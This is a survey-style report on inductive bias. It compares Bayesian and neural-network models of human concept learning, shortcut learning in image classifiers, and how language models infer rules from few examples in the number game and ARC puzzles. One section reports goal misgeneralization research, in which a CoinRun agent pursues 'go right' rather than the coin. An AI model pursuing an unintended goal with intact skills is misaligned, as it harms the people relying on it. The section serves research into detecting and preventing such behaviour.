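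Timothy Rogers and McClelland described an example in 2004. They trained a network to report the properties of plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly, without telling it how the species were related. The network first learned to distinguish plants from animals, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. A researcher could summarize its knowledge as a tree, but the network stored that knowledge only as connection strengths.

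Griffiths and other Bayesian researchers answered in the same issue of the journal. They argued for starting with the problem that people have to solve. A Bayesian modeller can then build one model with a tree, another with rules and a third with a spatial map, and see which inductive bias best matches people's judgements. A traditional network also has a bias, but it is hard to state or deliberately change. In *How to Grow a Mind*, Tenenbaum and colleagues go further, saying that denying the brain encodes rich structured knowledge goes against a strong consensus in cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Yet they also say that the biggest remaining obstacle for their approach is explaining how neurons could represent such knowledge.

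One argument for explicit structure is that a single sentence can change what people expect. A child who hears that dolphins are mammals can move them to another branch of the tree and infer that they breathe air. Rogers and McClelland's network would need many small adjustments to its connections to make the same change. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2010, because Lake and Baroni's network, described in the last section, responds to new examples while its connections stay fixed.

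Lake and colleagues have since looked inside a network that learned to imitate Tenenbaum's model of the number game. The network grouped sets of numbers by the kind of rule behind them, such as powers, multiples or even numbers, without being given labels for these kinds. This supports the connectionist claim that a network can develop something like a structured hypothesis space. But the network learned from exercises that the Bayesian model had generated with explicit rules and intervals, so the finding isn't evidence that ordinary experience would produce the same structure.

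People's judgements may not settle the dispute. If a network and a tree predict the same answers, choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how the knowledge develops or how brain damage affects it. The tree is a useful description either way, but Bayesian researchers who call it a mental representation are making a further claim.

### The mistakes people make

The remaining objection is that people depart from Bayesian models in systematic ways. For example, the order of trials affects how far adults narrow the meaning of a new word. If the models described human learning correctly, their errors should be mostly noise. Since some of the errors are systematic, the models must be missing part of how people learn.

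In August 2026, Lake and colleagues measured how much of this behaviour a more flexible model could capture. They used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 30 million adjustable connections. They first trained it on 100,000 sets of examples generated by Tenenbaum's number-game model, until its answers nearly matched that model's. They then trained it further on people's answers to 178 sets of numbers, using another 26 sets to decide when to stop and 51 new sets for the final test.

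The table compares this network with several alternatives on the new sets. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual proportions of people who accepted each number.

| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Bayesian model with priors fitted to people | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with priors and likelihoods fitted to people | 0.78 | 0.166 |
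| Network trained only to imitate the Bayesian model | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network trained on both in turn | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The Bayesian model doesn't match people's judgements about the set {66, 78}. It gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People lean towards even numbers, and the final network's answers match a weight of about 0.46 on that hypothesis. The size principle explains almost all of the Bayesian model's preference for multiples of 6. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so two examples favour the multiples by $(50/16)^2$, or about 9.8 to 1.

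A higher prior for even numbers could offset the size principle after a particular number of examples, but not after every number, because the principle's effect grows with each example. A prior ten times as high would make "even numbers" and "multiples of 6" nearly equally probable after two examples, but if a third multiple of 6 followed, the size principle would again favour "multiples of 6" by about 3 to 1. This may help explain why fitting a separate prior for each of the 5,084 hypotheses barely improved the model's predictions.

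A weaker size principle would explain more. If people gave the sampling assumption a weight of 0.2, which Navarro and colleagues consider typical, the two examples would favour "multiples of 6" by only about 2.9 to 1. Bazigaran and Sohn found that removing the size principle slightly improves the fit, which also suggests that its effect is weak.

The final network also gives some weight to "numbers ending in 6", even though 78 does not end in 6. A strict Bayesian learner gives that hypothesis a probability of zero, whatever its prior. After {8, 80, 48}, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior of 0.89, while people and the final network also lean towards even numbers and numbers ending in 8. People also accepted all the numbers in the eighties, which even the final network did not predict.

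Lake and colleagues applied the same two-stage training to three other kinds of concept learning.

In the wudsy task, the network was trained first to imitate a Bayesian model that favours short logical rules, then on people's answers. Its predictions for the last eight sets of objects correlated 0.88 with people's answers, compared with 0.87 after imitating the Bayesian model alone and 0.57 after training only on people's answers. The second stage reduced the typical error from 0.214 to 0.190 and moved the network towards simpler rules. For example, when the rule was "the only blue or green object", both people and the network leaned towards accepting any blue or green object. Most of the test used concepts from training, with different examples, but the second stage also improved predictions for the 11 concepts that were new to the network.

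The next case used four of the six category types that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied, with answers from 48 people aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87. The researchers gave the network adjustable signals for age group and stage of practice, and its predicted learning curves correlated 0.94 with the real ones. But the network was more accurate overall than the people, scoring 87% to the younger group's 79% and 78% to the older group's 66%. A network trained on answers from an earlier experiment predicted these results nearly as well as one trained on this experiment's own data.

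The last case used Lake and Baroni's invented language of coloured circles. This time, the researchers trained the network on the answers of 166 new participants instead of building people's typical mistakes into the training by hand. It predicted the original results slightly better than the hand-designed version, but it did not reproduce the mistakes in the right proportions. People treated every word as the name of one circle in 24% of their errors, and the network did so in 44%. Another common mistake, putting the circles in the order of the words when the rule reversed it, made up 23% of the relevant human errors but 7% of the network's.

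Supporters of the Bayesian account can point out that in all four cases, the network without Bayesian training gave the lowest probability to people's actual answers. It could not learn powers, multiples and intervals from only 178 sets. The advantage of Bayesian training was small in the number game, though, and the network without it had a lower typical error than the original Bayesian model. Lake and colleagues also note that a network can learn directly from people when there is enough data, so the results do not prove that Bayesian training is always necessary.

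Griffiths and colleagues had argued years earlier that a correct account of the mechanism people use to learn should fit their behaviour better than a correct account of the problem they are solving, because it also captures the effects of the mechanism's limits. So a network that fits behaviour better than a Bayesian model is compatible with a computational-level Bayesian theory, though it is harder to reconcile with the claim that people use the particular priors and likelihoods in Tenenbaum's model.

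Connectionists can reply that predictions improved in every case once the network could depart from the Bayesian model. In the number game, a Bayesian model could recover most of the improvement only when the researchers fitted its likelihoods as well as its priors, which took 518,569 adjustable parameters. Such a model keeps the form of Bayes' rule, but it has the flexibility that Bowers and Davis criticize. It also no longer follows the size principle, since each hypothesis can assign any probabilities to the numbers.

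Neither side can yet say exactly what people do instead. Lake and colleagues describe the trained network mainly as a mixture of hypotheses from the original Bayesian model, so their analysis could miss a hypothesis missing from that model. They also warn that the two stages of training do not represent stages in a child's development. To find out which initial assumptions bring a network closest to people, they propose starting identical networks from rival Bayesian models, training them on the same human answers and comparing their predictions.

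## Why trained networks settle on coincidental features

Engineers usually teach a network to classify images by giving it labelled pictures and adjusting its connections until its labels are right. They don't tell it which features to use. If every cow in the collection stands on grass and no other picture contains grass, the network can label every picture correctly using either "has the shape of a cow" or "contains grass". "Contains grass" is a *coincidental concept*, one that fits the examples but is not the one the engineers intended.

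Training scores a network only on its labels, so the network is in the same position as a learner who assumes weak sampling. All the rules that label every example correctly have the same likelihood, and only the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

### Two features that always agree

A classifier with just two inputs is enough to show how training makes this choice. Suppose it has to separate red squares from blue circles. The shape input is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The colour input is +3 for red and −3 for blue, so colour is coded three times as strongly. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

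$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{shape} + w_c \times \text{colour}$$

The target score is +1 for red squares and −1 for blue circles. Both targets give the same equation, $w_s + 3w_c = 1$, which has infinitely many solutions.

*Gradient descent*, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight a little, in proportion to how much the adjustment reduces the error. A change in the colour weight has three times the effect of an equal change in the shape weight, so every step moves the colour weight three times as far. If both weights start at zero, the colour weight stays three times as large as the shape weight until they reach 0.3 and 0.1, where the error is zero and training stops. The table compares this result with two other solutions. The last column gives the score for a blue square, which never appeared in training.

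| Solution | Shape weight | Colour weight | Sum of squared weights | Score for a blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Colour only | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | −1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The trained classifier puts the blue square with the blue circles. Colour contributes nine times as much to the score as shape does, because coding colour more strongly increases both its input and its weight.

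*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the same behaviour in a larger model. When many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, gradient descent from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. A Bayesian learner whose prior for each weight was a bell curve centred on zero would choose the same set, so the training method acts like a prior even though nobody specified one.

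A thousand more red squares and blue circles would only repeat the same equation. A single blue square labelled as a square adds a second equation, $w_s - 3w_c = 1$, and only the shape-only weights satisfy both. But if only 2% of the items are such counterexamples, gradient descent corrects the reliance on colour about 140 times more slowly than it learned the original pattern, so a short training run could still produce a classifier that relies on colour.

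### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. A standard test uses new items from the same source as the training data. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, nearly every cow in the test images will too, and a network that only detects grass will pass.

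In their small demonstration, a network learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could separate them: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the objects could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position.

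The network in the demonstration had a separate connection for every pixel, which makes position easy to use. A *convolutional* network applies the same small pattern detectors across the image, and according to Geirhos and colleagues this design would have prevented the network from taking that shortcut. They list the training data, the measure of error and the training method as other sources of inductive bias. The usual measure of error can lead a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and gradient descent favours simple functions. This tendency is often called *simplicity bias*. What counts as simple depends on what the learner is built from, just as the length of a rule depends on the grammar it is written in.

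The same thing happens outside toy examples. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### Texture and shape in photographs

The best-known test of what image classifiers rely on sets shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each image to people for 300 milliseconds and gave the same images to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

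The measure, *shape bias*, is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

It was 95.9% for people and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the networks. ResNet-50, a widely used design, scored 22.1%.

The training photographs help to explain the difference. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The restricted network scored only 10.0% on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the design could evidently learn to use shape, but it could classify ordinary photographs without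 it.

Later work has challenged the word "texture". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three problems with the original test. The borrowed textures also carried pieces of shape, such as contours. The textures filled the background as well as the object, so the texture cue covered more of the picture. People answered by clicking icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Two other papers support the first two criticisms. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows conflict images in which the supposed texture cue is largely shape information. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures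 had.

Burgert and colleagues instead tested 20 people and several networks on pictures with one kind of information removed at a time, and measured how much of their original accuracy remained. They cut each picture into nine pieces and shuffled them to disrupt the overall shape, and used 36 pieces to disrupt local shape as well.

| Information disrupted | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
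|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | – | – |
| Overall shape | 83% | – | – |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. The texture figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in their own checks a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place. The two methods also measure different things. Removing a cue shows whether a network can manage without it, while a conflict image shows which of two conflicting cues the network follows.

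Both methods still show that older networks depend more on small details than people do, and that training can reduce this difference. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), training modelled on how human vision develops reduced it. But in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still went mostly by texture on conflict images, while those that also learned from language relied markedly more on shape.

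### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour and colleagues found that engineers often can't predict which shortcut a network will learn, because inductive bias doesn't always lead to the same one. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones.

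D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. Training the two-feature classifier is an example. If the shape weight starts at 0.5 instead of zero, training ends with a shape weight of 0.55 and a color weight of 0.15. These weights fit the red squares and blue circles perfectly, but a blue square now scores +0.1, so the classifier classifies it by shape.

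The same problem appeared in models intended for practical use. Ten versions of a network for detecting eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. In another experiment, 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, were nearly equal in accuracy at judging how similar two sentences are, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between how strongly a version associated each job with women and the share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

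When a process is underspecified, a model that follows the intended rule can score as well on the test as one that relies on a coincidental feature, so engineers have no reason to choose it based on the score. In other cases, the coincidental feature improves the score. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so a classifier that ignored them could score worse.

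### The agent that ran past the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which it must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The coin was at the right end of all 100,000 training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

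When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can do more harm.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why a coin count alone can be misleading. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of those coins probably lay in the agent's path.

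Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than going right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different coincidental concepts from the same levels.

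Another of their experiments closely resembles the two-feature example. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In training, the reward had never distinguished colour from shape, and the agent's inductive bias favoured colour.

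In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, repeated the experiment and reported that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze agent trained to find cheese was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within the upper right corner, but the agent continued to use location until that region was quite large.

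### Do larger models and more data solve the problem?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It compared 194 *vision-language models*, which learn to match pictures with text and had between 63 million and 3.6 billion adjustable connections, on three tasks. ImageNet measured general accuracy. In CelebA, the models had to judge whether a person was blonde, with gender as the misleading cue. In UrbanCars, they had to judge whether a car was a city type or a country type, with the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, as misleading cues.

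For the last two tasks, performance means accuracy on whichever combination of cues a model handled worst, such as a pickup truck on a city street beside a traffic light. The table shows how closely the ranking of models by size, or by amount of training data, matched their ranking by performance. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet | One misleading cue | Two misleading cues |
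|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only model size varied, larger models did 2.6 percentage points better on ImageNet but 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The drop on UrbanCars is uncertain, because larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Three models with nearly equal ImageNet scores got 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars combination. The 31.2% score is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which is consistent with the model often basing its answer on the surroundings.

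Data quality also mattered. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. The two groups of models also differed in other ways, but models of the same design still tended to score higher when trained on larger collections and on filtered ones.

Other studies find that making a model larger improves its overall accuracy more than it prevents shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models often relied on them. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined models that score answers about images. Models with eight billion connections were more accurate overall than those with two or four billion, but all three sizes did poorly when the test data differed most from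 the training data.

A model can also have the information it needs and not use it. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested models that combine text with video and sound on clips where the text points to the wrong answer. The models followed the text on 53% to 65% of these clips, but got 63% to 73% of the same clips right when the text was removed. Increasing the language component from 0.5 to 1.7 billion connections made no consistent difference.

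These comparisons stop at models with eight billion connections, so their results may not hold for the largest current models. There is better evidence that more data helps, but the benefit depends on what the data contain. Geirhos and colleagues warned in their paper on shortcuts that larger collections usually keep the same coincidences. The CoinRun results suggest that it helps to include even a small share of examples in which the intended feature and the coincidental one lead to different answers. A larger collection of web pictures probably helps when it includes more cars in unusual places. Engineers can also change the training method so that the network learns a different rule from among those that fit the examples, which a later section covers.

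### Coincidental cues in people and animals

Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues report that rats once learned a maze that seemed to require colour vision, which rats barely have. The rats had smelled the different paints on the walls. Students who memorize a chapter can do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. People also recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, though they cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing.

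*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, by Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), attributes people's advantage to strong common-sense priors from evolution, experience or both. Statistical learning systems typically rely on correlations instead. Both people and machines overgeneralize, people by stereotyping and language models by stating falsehoods.

The texture experiments can't show whether people would avoid the networks' mistakes if they had learned from the same examples. The adults and the networks classified the same test pictures, but the adults had a lifetime of experience with objects, while the networks had trained only on labelled photographs. Smith and colleagues' work with toddlers suggests that even the preference for shape may depend on experience.

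A fairer test would give people and networks the same ambiguous training set. The stars and moons would work, but Geirhos and colleagues only state that people typically classify them by shape and report no measurements. The "wudsy" task comes closer, since Lake and colleagues' network made the same mistake as people about "the largest blue object". That network had been trained on short logical rules, so its inductive bias was unusually close to what psychologists attribute to people. The result suggests that people and networks can make the same mistake when their inductive biases are similar, but it doesn't show how an ordinary image classifier would compare with a person who had seen only the same pictures.

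## What language models infer from a few examples in a prompt

The image classifiers and game-playing agents in the last section learned by changing their connections. A language model can also pick up a task without changing them, from a few examples in its *prompt*, the text it receives as input. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A prompt might pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then end with Turkey. Both examples fit "the capital" and "the largest city", so a model that answers Ankara or Istanbul has in effect chosen between the two concepts.

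### The prompt as evidence about the task

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and three colleagues proposed that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian inference. The text that a model trains on comes from many kinds of document, including lists of capitals and lists of large cities. A network that predicts the next word well has to work out from the earlier words which kind of document it is in, and it can process a prompt in the same way. On this account, the probability of a continuation *y* is

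$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\,P(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

where *c* runs through the tasks that occur in the training text. This is hypothesis averaging, with tasks as the hypotheses and their frequency in training as the prior.

Suppose that a list can only pair countries with their capitals or with their largest cities, and that lists of capitals are nine times as common. Paris and Tokyo are equally likely to appear in either kind of list, so an ideal model completes Turkey with Ankara with probability 0.9 and Istanbul with probability 0.1. Adding Peru and Lima doesn't change these probabilities, because Lima is both the capital and the largest city. Adding Brazil and Brasília rules out a list of largest cities.

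Xie and his colleagues proved their result for artificial text produced by a mixture of simple statistical processes, and they assumed that the network had learned the training text perfectly. Large models learn from ordinary text and learn it imperfectly, so experiments are needed to find out whether they behave this way.

One test of whether language models learn from a prompt as a Bayesian would relies on the fact that a Bayesian learner's predictions stay the same, on average, when it updates on its own guesses. For example, the learner who has drawn one black marble from a bag expects the next to be black with probability 0.955. If it imagines drawing another black marble, that probability rises to 0.976, and if it imagines drawing a white one, the probability falls to 0.5. The average, weighted by how likely each draw is, is still 0.955. In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes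 checked whether language models' predictions have this property when the models continue a series with their own guesses. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Ritwik Gupta and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). They showed models the results of flipping biased coins. The models often started with poor expectations about the coin, but they updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires as they saw more flips. The two findings are compatible because a model can update roughly correctly without meeting an exact mathematical condition. But the coin experiments involved only one unknown number, rather than the many different kinds of candidates that an ambiguous concept allows.

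### Language models play the number game

The number game is a closer test. Players see a few numbers and judge which others fit the same concept. Bazigaran and Sohn gave all 255 example sets from the human data to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They asked it about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged its answers over ten runs. The table shows how far several versions of the Bayesian model diverged from people and from o1-mini. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

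| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, with two settings fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Given one number (15, 10 or 43), o1-mini accepted that number and little else, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers with a shared property, such as multiples of five. After four examples, o1-mini matched the full Bayesian model about as closely as people did.

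The best fit to o1-mini came from the version of the Bayesian model that fitted people worst. This version ignores the prior and picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which is the smallest one that contains the examples. After the single example 15, that hypothesis is "15", because the hypothesis space includes intervals of length one. When there are more examples and they are far apart, a rule such as "multiples of five" may contain fewer numbers than any interval that covers them. Choosing the smallest hypothesis is the subset principle, which also failed to describe how adults extend a word after seeing it applied to one Dalmatian.

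o1-mini could produce a good fit without calculating likelihoods if it tends to answer "no" when the evidence is thin. Also, each human figure is an average over at least nine people, whereas each o1-mini figure is an average over ten runs of one model. The human figures could therefore look like hypothesis averaging even if each person followed a single hypothesis.

The model matches people better without the size principle (0.33) than with it (0.36). This fits the earlier evidence that the principle has only a weak effect on people, but it does not show that they ignore the sizes of concepts. Both versions split the prior evenly between mathematical rules and intervals, without fitting that split to the data. The fitted model keeps the size principle and does better than either, at 0.30. However, Bazigaran and Sohn fitted the settings only for the full model, so this comparison unfairly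 favors the size principle. The fitted version gave 90% of the prior to mathematical rules and allowed for some random answers, and the variant without the size principle might have improved just as much if it had been fitted too.

For o1-mini, removing the size principle raised the divergence from 0.56 to 0.65. The model's answers thus seem to depend more on a concept's size than people's answers do, and less on how plausible the concept is to begin with.

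Bazigaran and Sohn also tried three other models, which gave less systematic answers. DeepSeek-V3 mostly accepted only the examples themselves, and Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number. All of these models are old as of late 2026, so the findings may not hold for their successors.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In the number game, researchers infer a model's concept from its yes-or-no answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to state their rules for solving visual puzzles. The puzzles were in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to work out the transformation and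 apply it to a new grid.

The puzzles came from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023). Each is about one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and together they have 480 test grids. Three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to give both the new grid and the rule. The models received the grids as rows of digits, each standing for a colour.

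Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An *intended* rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An *unintended* rule fits all the example pairs but relies on something else, so it is a coincidental concept as defined in the last section. A *wrong* rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by their number of cells, break ties by the arbitrary digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude's rule identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all the test grids.

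The table shows the share of correct grids, followed by a breakdown of the rules behind them. The models could use Python in this version of the test. The figures for people come from the 2023 study.

| | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
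| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

If we leave out the unclear rules, 91% of people's right answers came with the intended rule. o3 got slightly more grids right than people did. If we count only right grids with the intended rule, o3 solved 55% of the puzzles and people solved between 54% and 68%, depending on what the unclear rules meant.

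The same data show that a right answer can be weak evidence that a model has found the intended rule. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right about 96% of the time. When it stated an unintended rule, its grid was still right about 55% of the time, because a coincidental pattern in the examples often holds in the test grid too. We would give o3 a 57% chance of having stated the intended rule before seeing its grid, and only a 73% chance after seeing that the grid is right.

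People saw the grids as pictures, so they could not have used the digits as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they worked from digits. When o3 was given pictures instead, its share of correct grids fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. It often found the concept but misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong. The share of correct grids therefore overestimates how often o3 finds the intended concept when it works from digits and underestimates it when it works from pictures.

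A model's stated rule might not be the one that produced its answer. In the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid matched the stated rule more than 90% of the time, so the rule is a reasonable guide but not proof. The rules also varied between runs. Each model tried 48 test grids three times, and its three rules fell into the same class in only about 55% of cases. Some of this variation may come from the people who sorted the rules, since two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

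### What a high ARC score leaves open

Scores on ARC have risen quickly. In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 88% on a semi-private set of the original puzzles, above the 85% threshold for a competition's grand prize. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. Both scores count only correct output grids, so they don't show which rules the models inferred.

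Astra's 95% score is still some evidence that it mostly used the intended rules. If unintended rules gave it the right grid only about half the time, as they did for o3, it could hardly have scored 95% while using many of them. But that rate might not apply to a newer model on different puzzles. A model trained on many ARC puzzles may have learned which coincidences in the examples usually continue in the test grid, and a rule based on one of those would usually produce the right answer.

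Beger and colleagues found signs of this sort of practice in an earlier model, GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, which leaves the underlying puzzles unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the score fell from 79% to 65% on the original puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They interpret this as overfitting to the digits. The experiment is preliminary, and the model may also have read unfamiliar rows of punctuation less accurately.

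Testing the same rule more than once is a better check. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested eight models whose weights are public. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. If each puzzle had only one test grid, many of the partly solved puzzles would have counted as solved.

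A model can fail some of a puzzle's ten test grids because its rule fits the examples only by coincidence or because it makes mistakes applying the right rule, and the scores do not distinguish these causes. Results from a small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained only on these puzzles hint that coincidental rules cause some of the failures. The network solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and for 58% with 24. Extra examples rule out coincidental rules, but they also give the network more practice.

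The reviewers had checked that three examples were enough to make each rule unambiguous, meaning that with their human expectations about grids, they saw only one sensible candidate. Three examples can't rule out every other possible rule, by the counting argument at the start of this report.

Even people who design tests can disagree about how broadly a rule applies. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a 3 × 3 grid contains one grey cell, and the cell's position determines the colour of the whole row. Two groups have written programs to generate more examples of it. One kept the grids at 3 × 3, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the original examples. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested models' rules on the second group's versions of ARC puzzles and found about 3% accuracy. They attribute the low accuracy to the broader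 versions, which a solver would have had little reason to infer.

In their main experiment they gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models five further tasks for each of 400 original ARC puzzles:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work out what starting grid could have led to a given result

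The models produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tasks for only 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five for 1% to 8%. Part of the drop is due to having five chances to fail instead of one. No group of people did the same five tasks for comparison.

*PotARCin* examines cases where a model's program passed all the puzzle's examples and its original test, but the model then failed another task. For the original puzzles, the wrong answer contradicted the model's own program in about 79% of these cases, meaning the model had written a rule that worked but didn't follow it. In the other 21%, the wrong answer agreed with the program, so the program must have differed from the intended rule somewhere beyond the examples. Coincidental rules therefore seem to explain a minority of these failures, although selecting cases with a working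 program leaves out many of the puzzles where a model misunderstood the rule from the start.

### Training a model to weigh the evidence

If language models do not weigh hypotheses well by default, training might teach them to. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a Bayesian learner. In their main task, the model recommends flights to a user over five rounds. Each round, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the user preferred.

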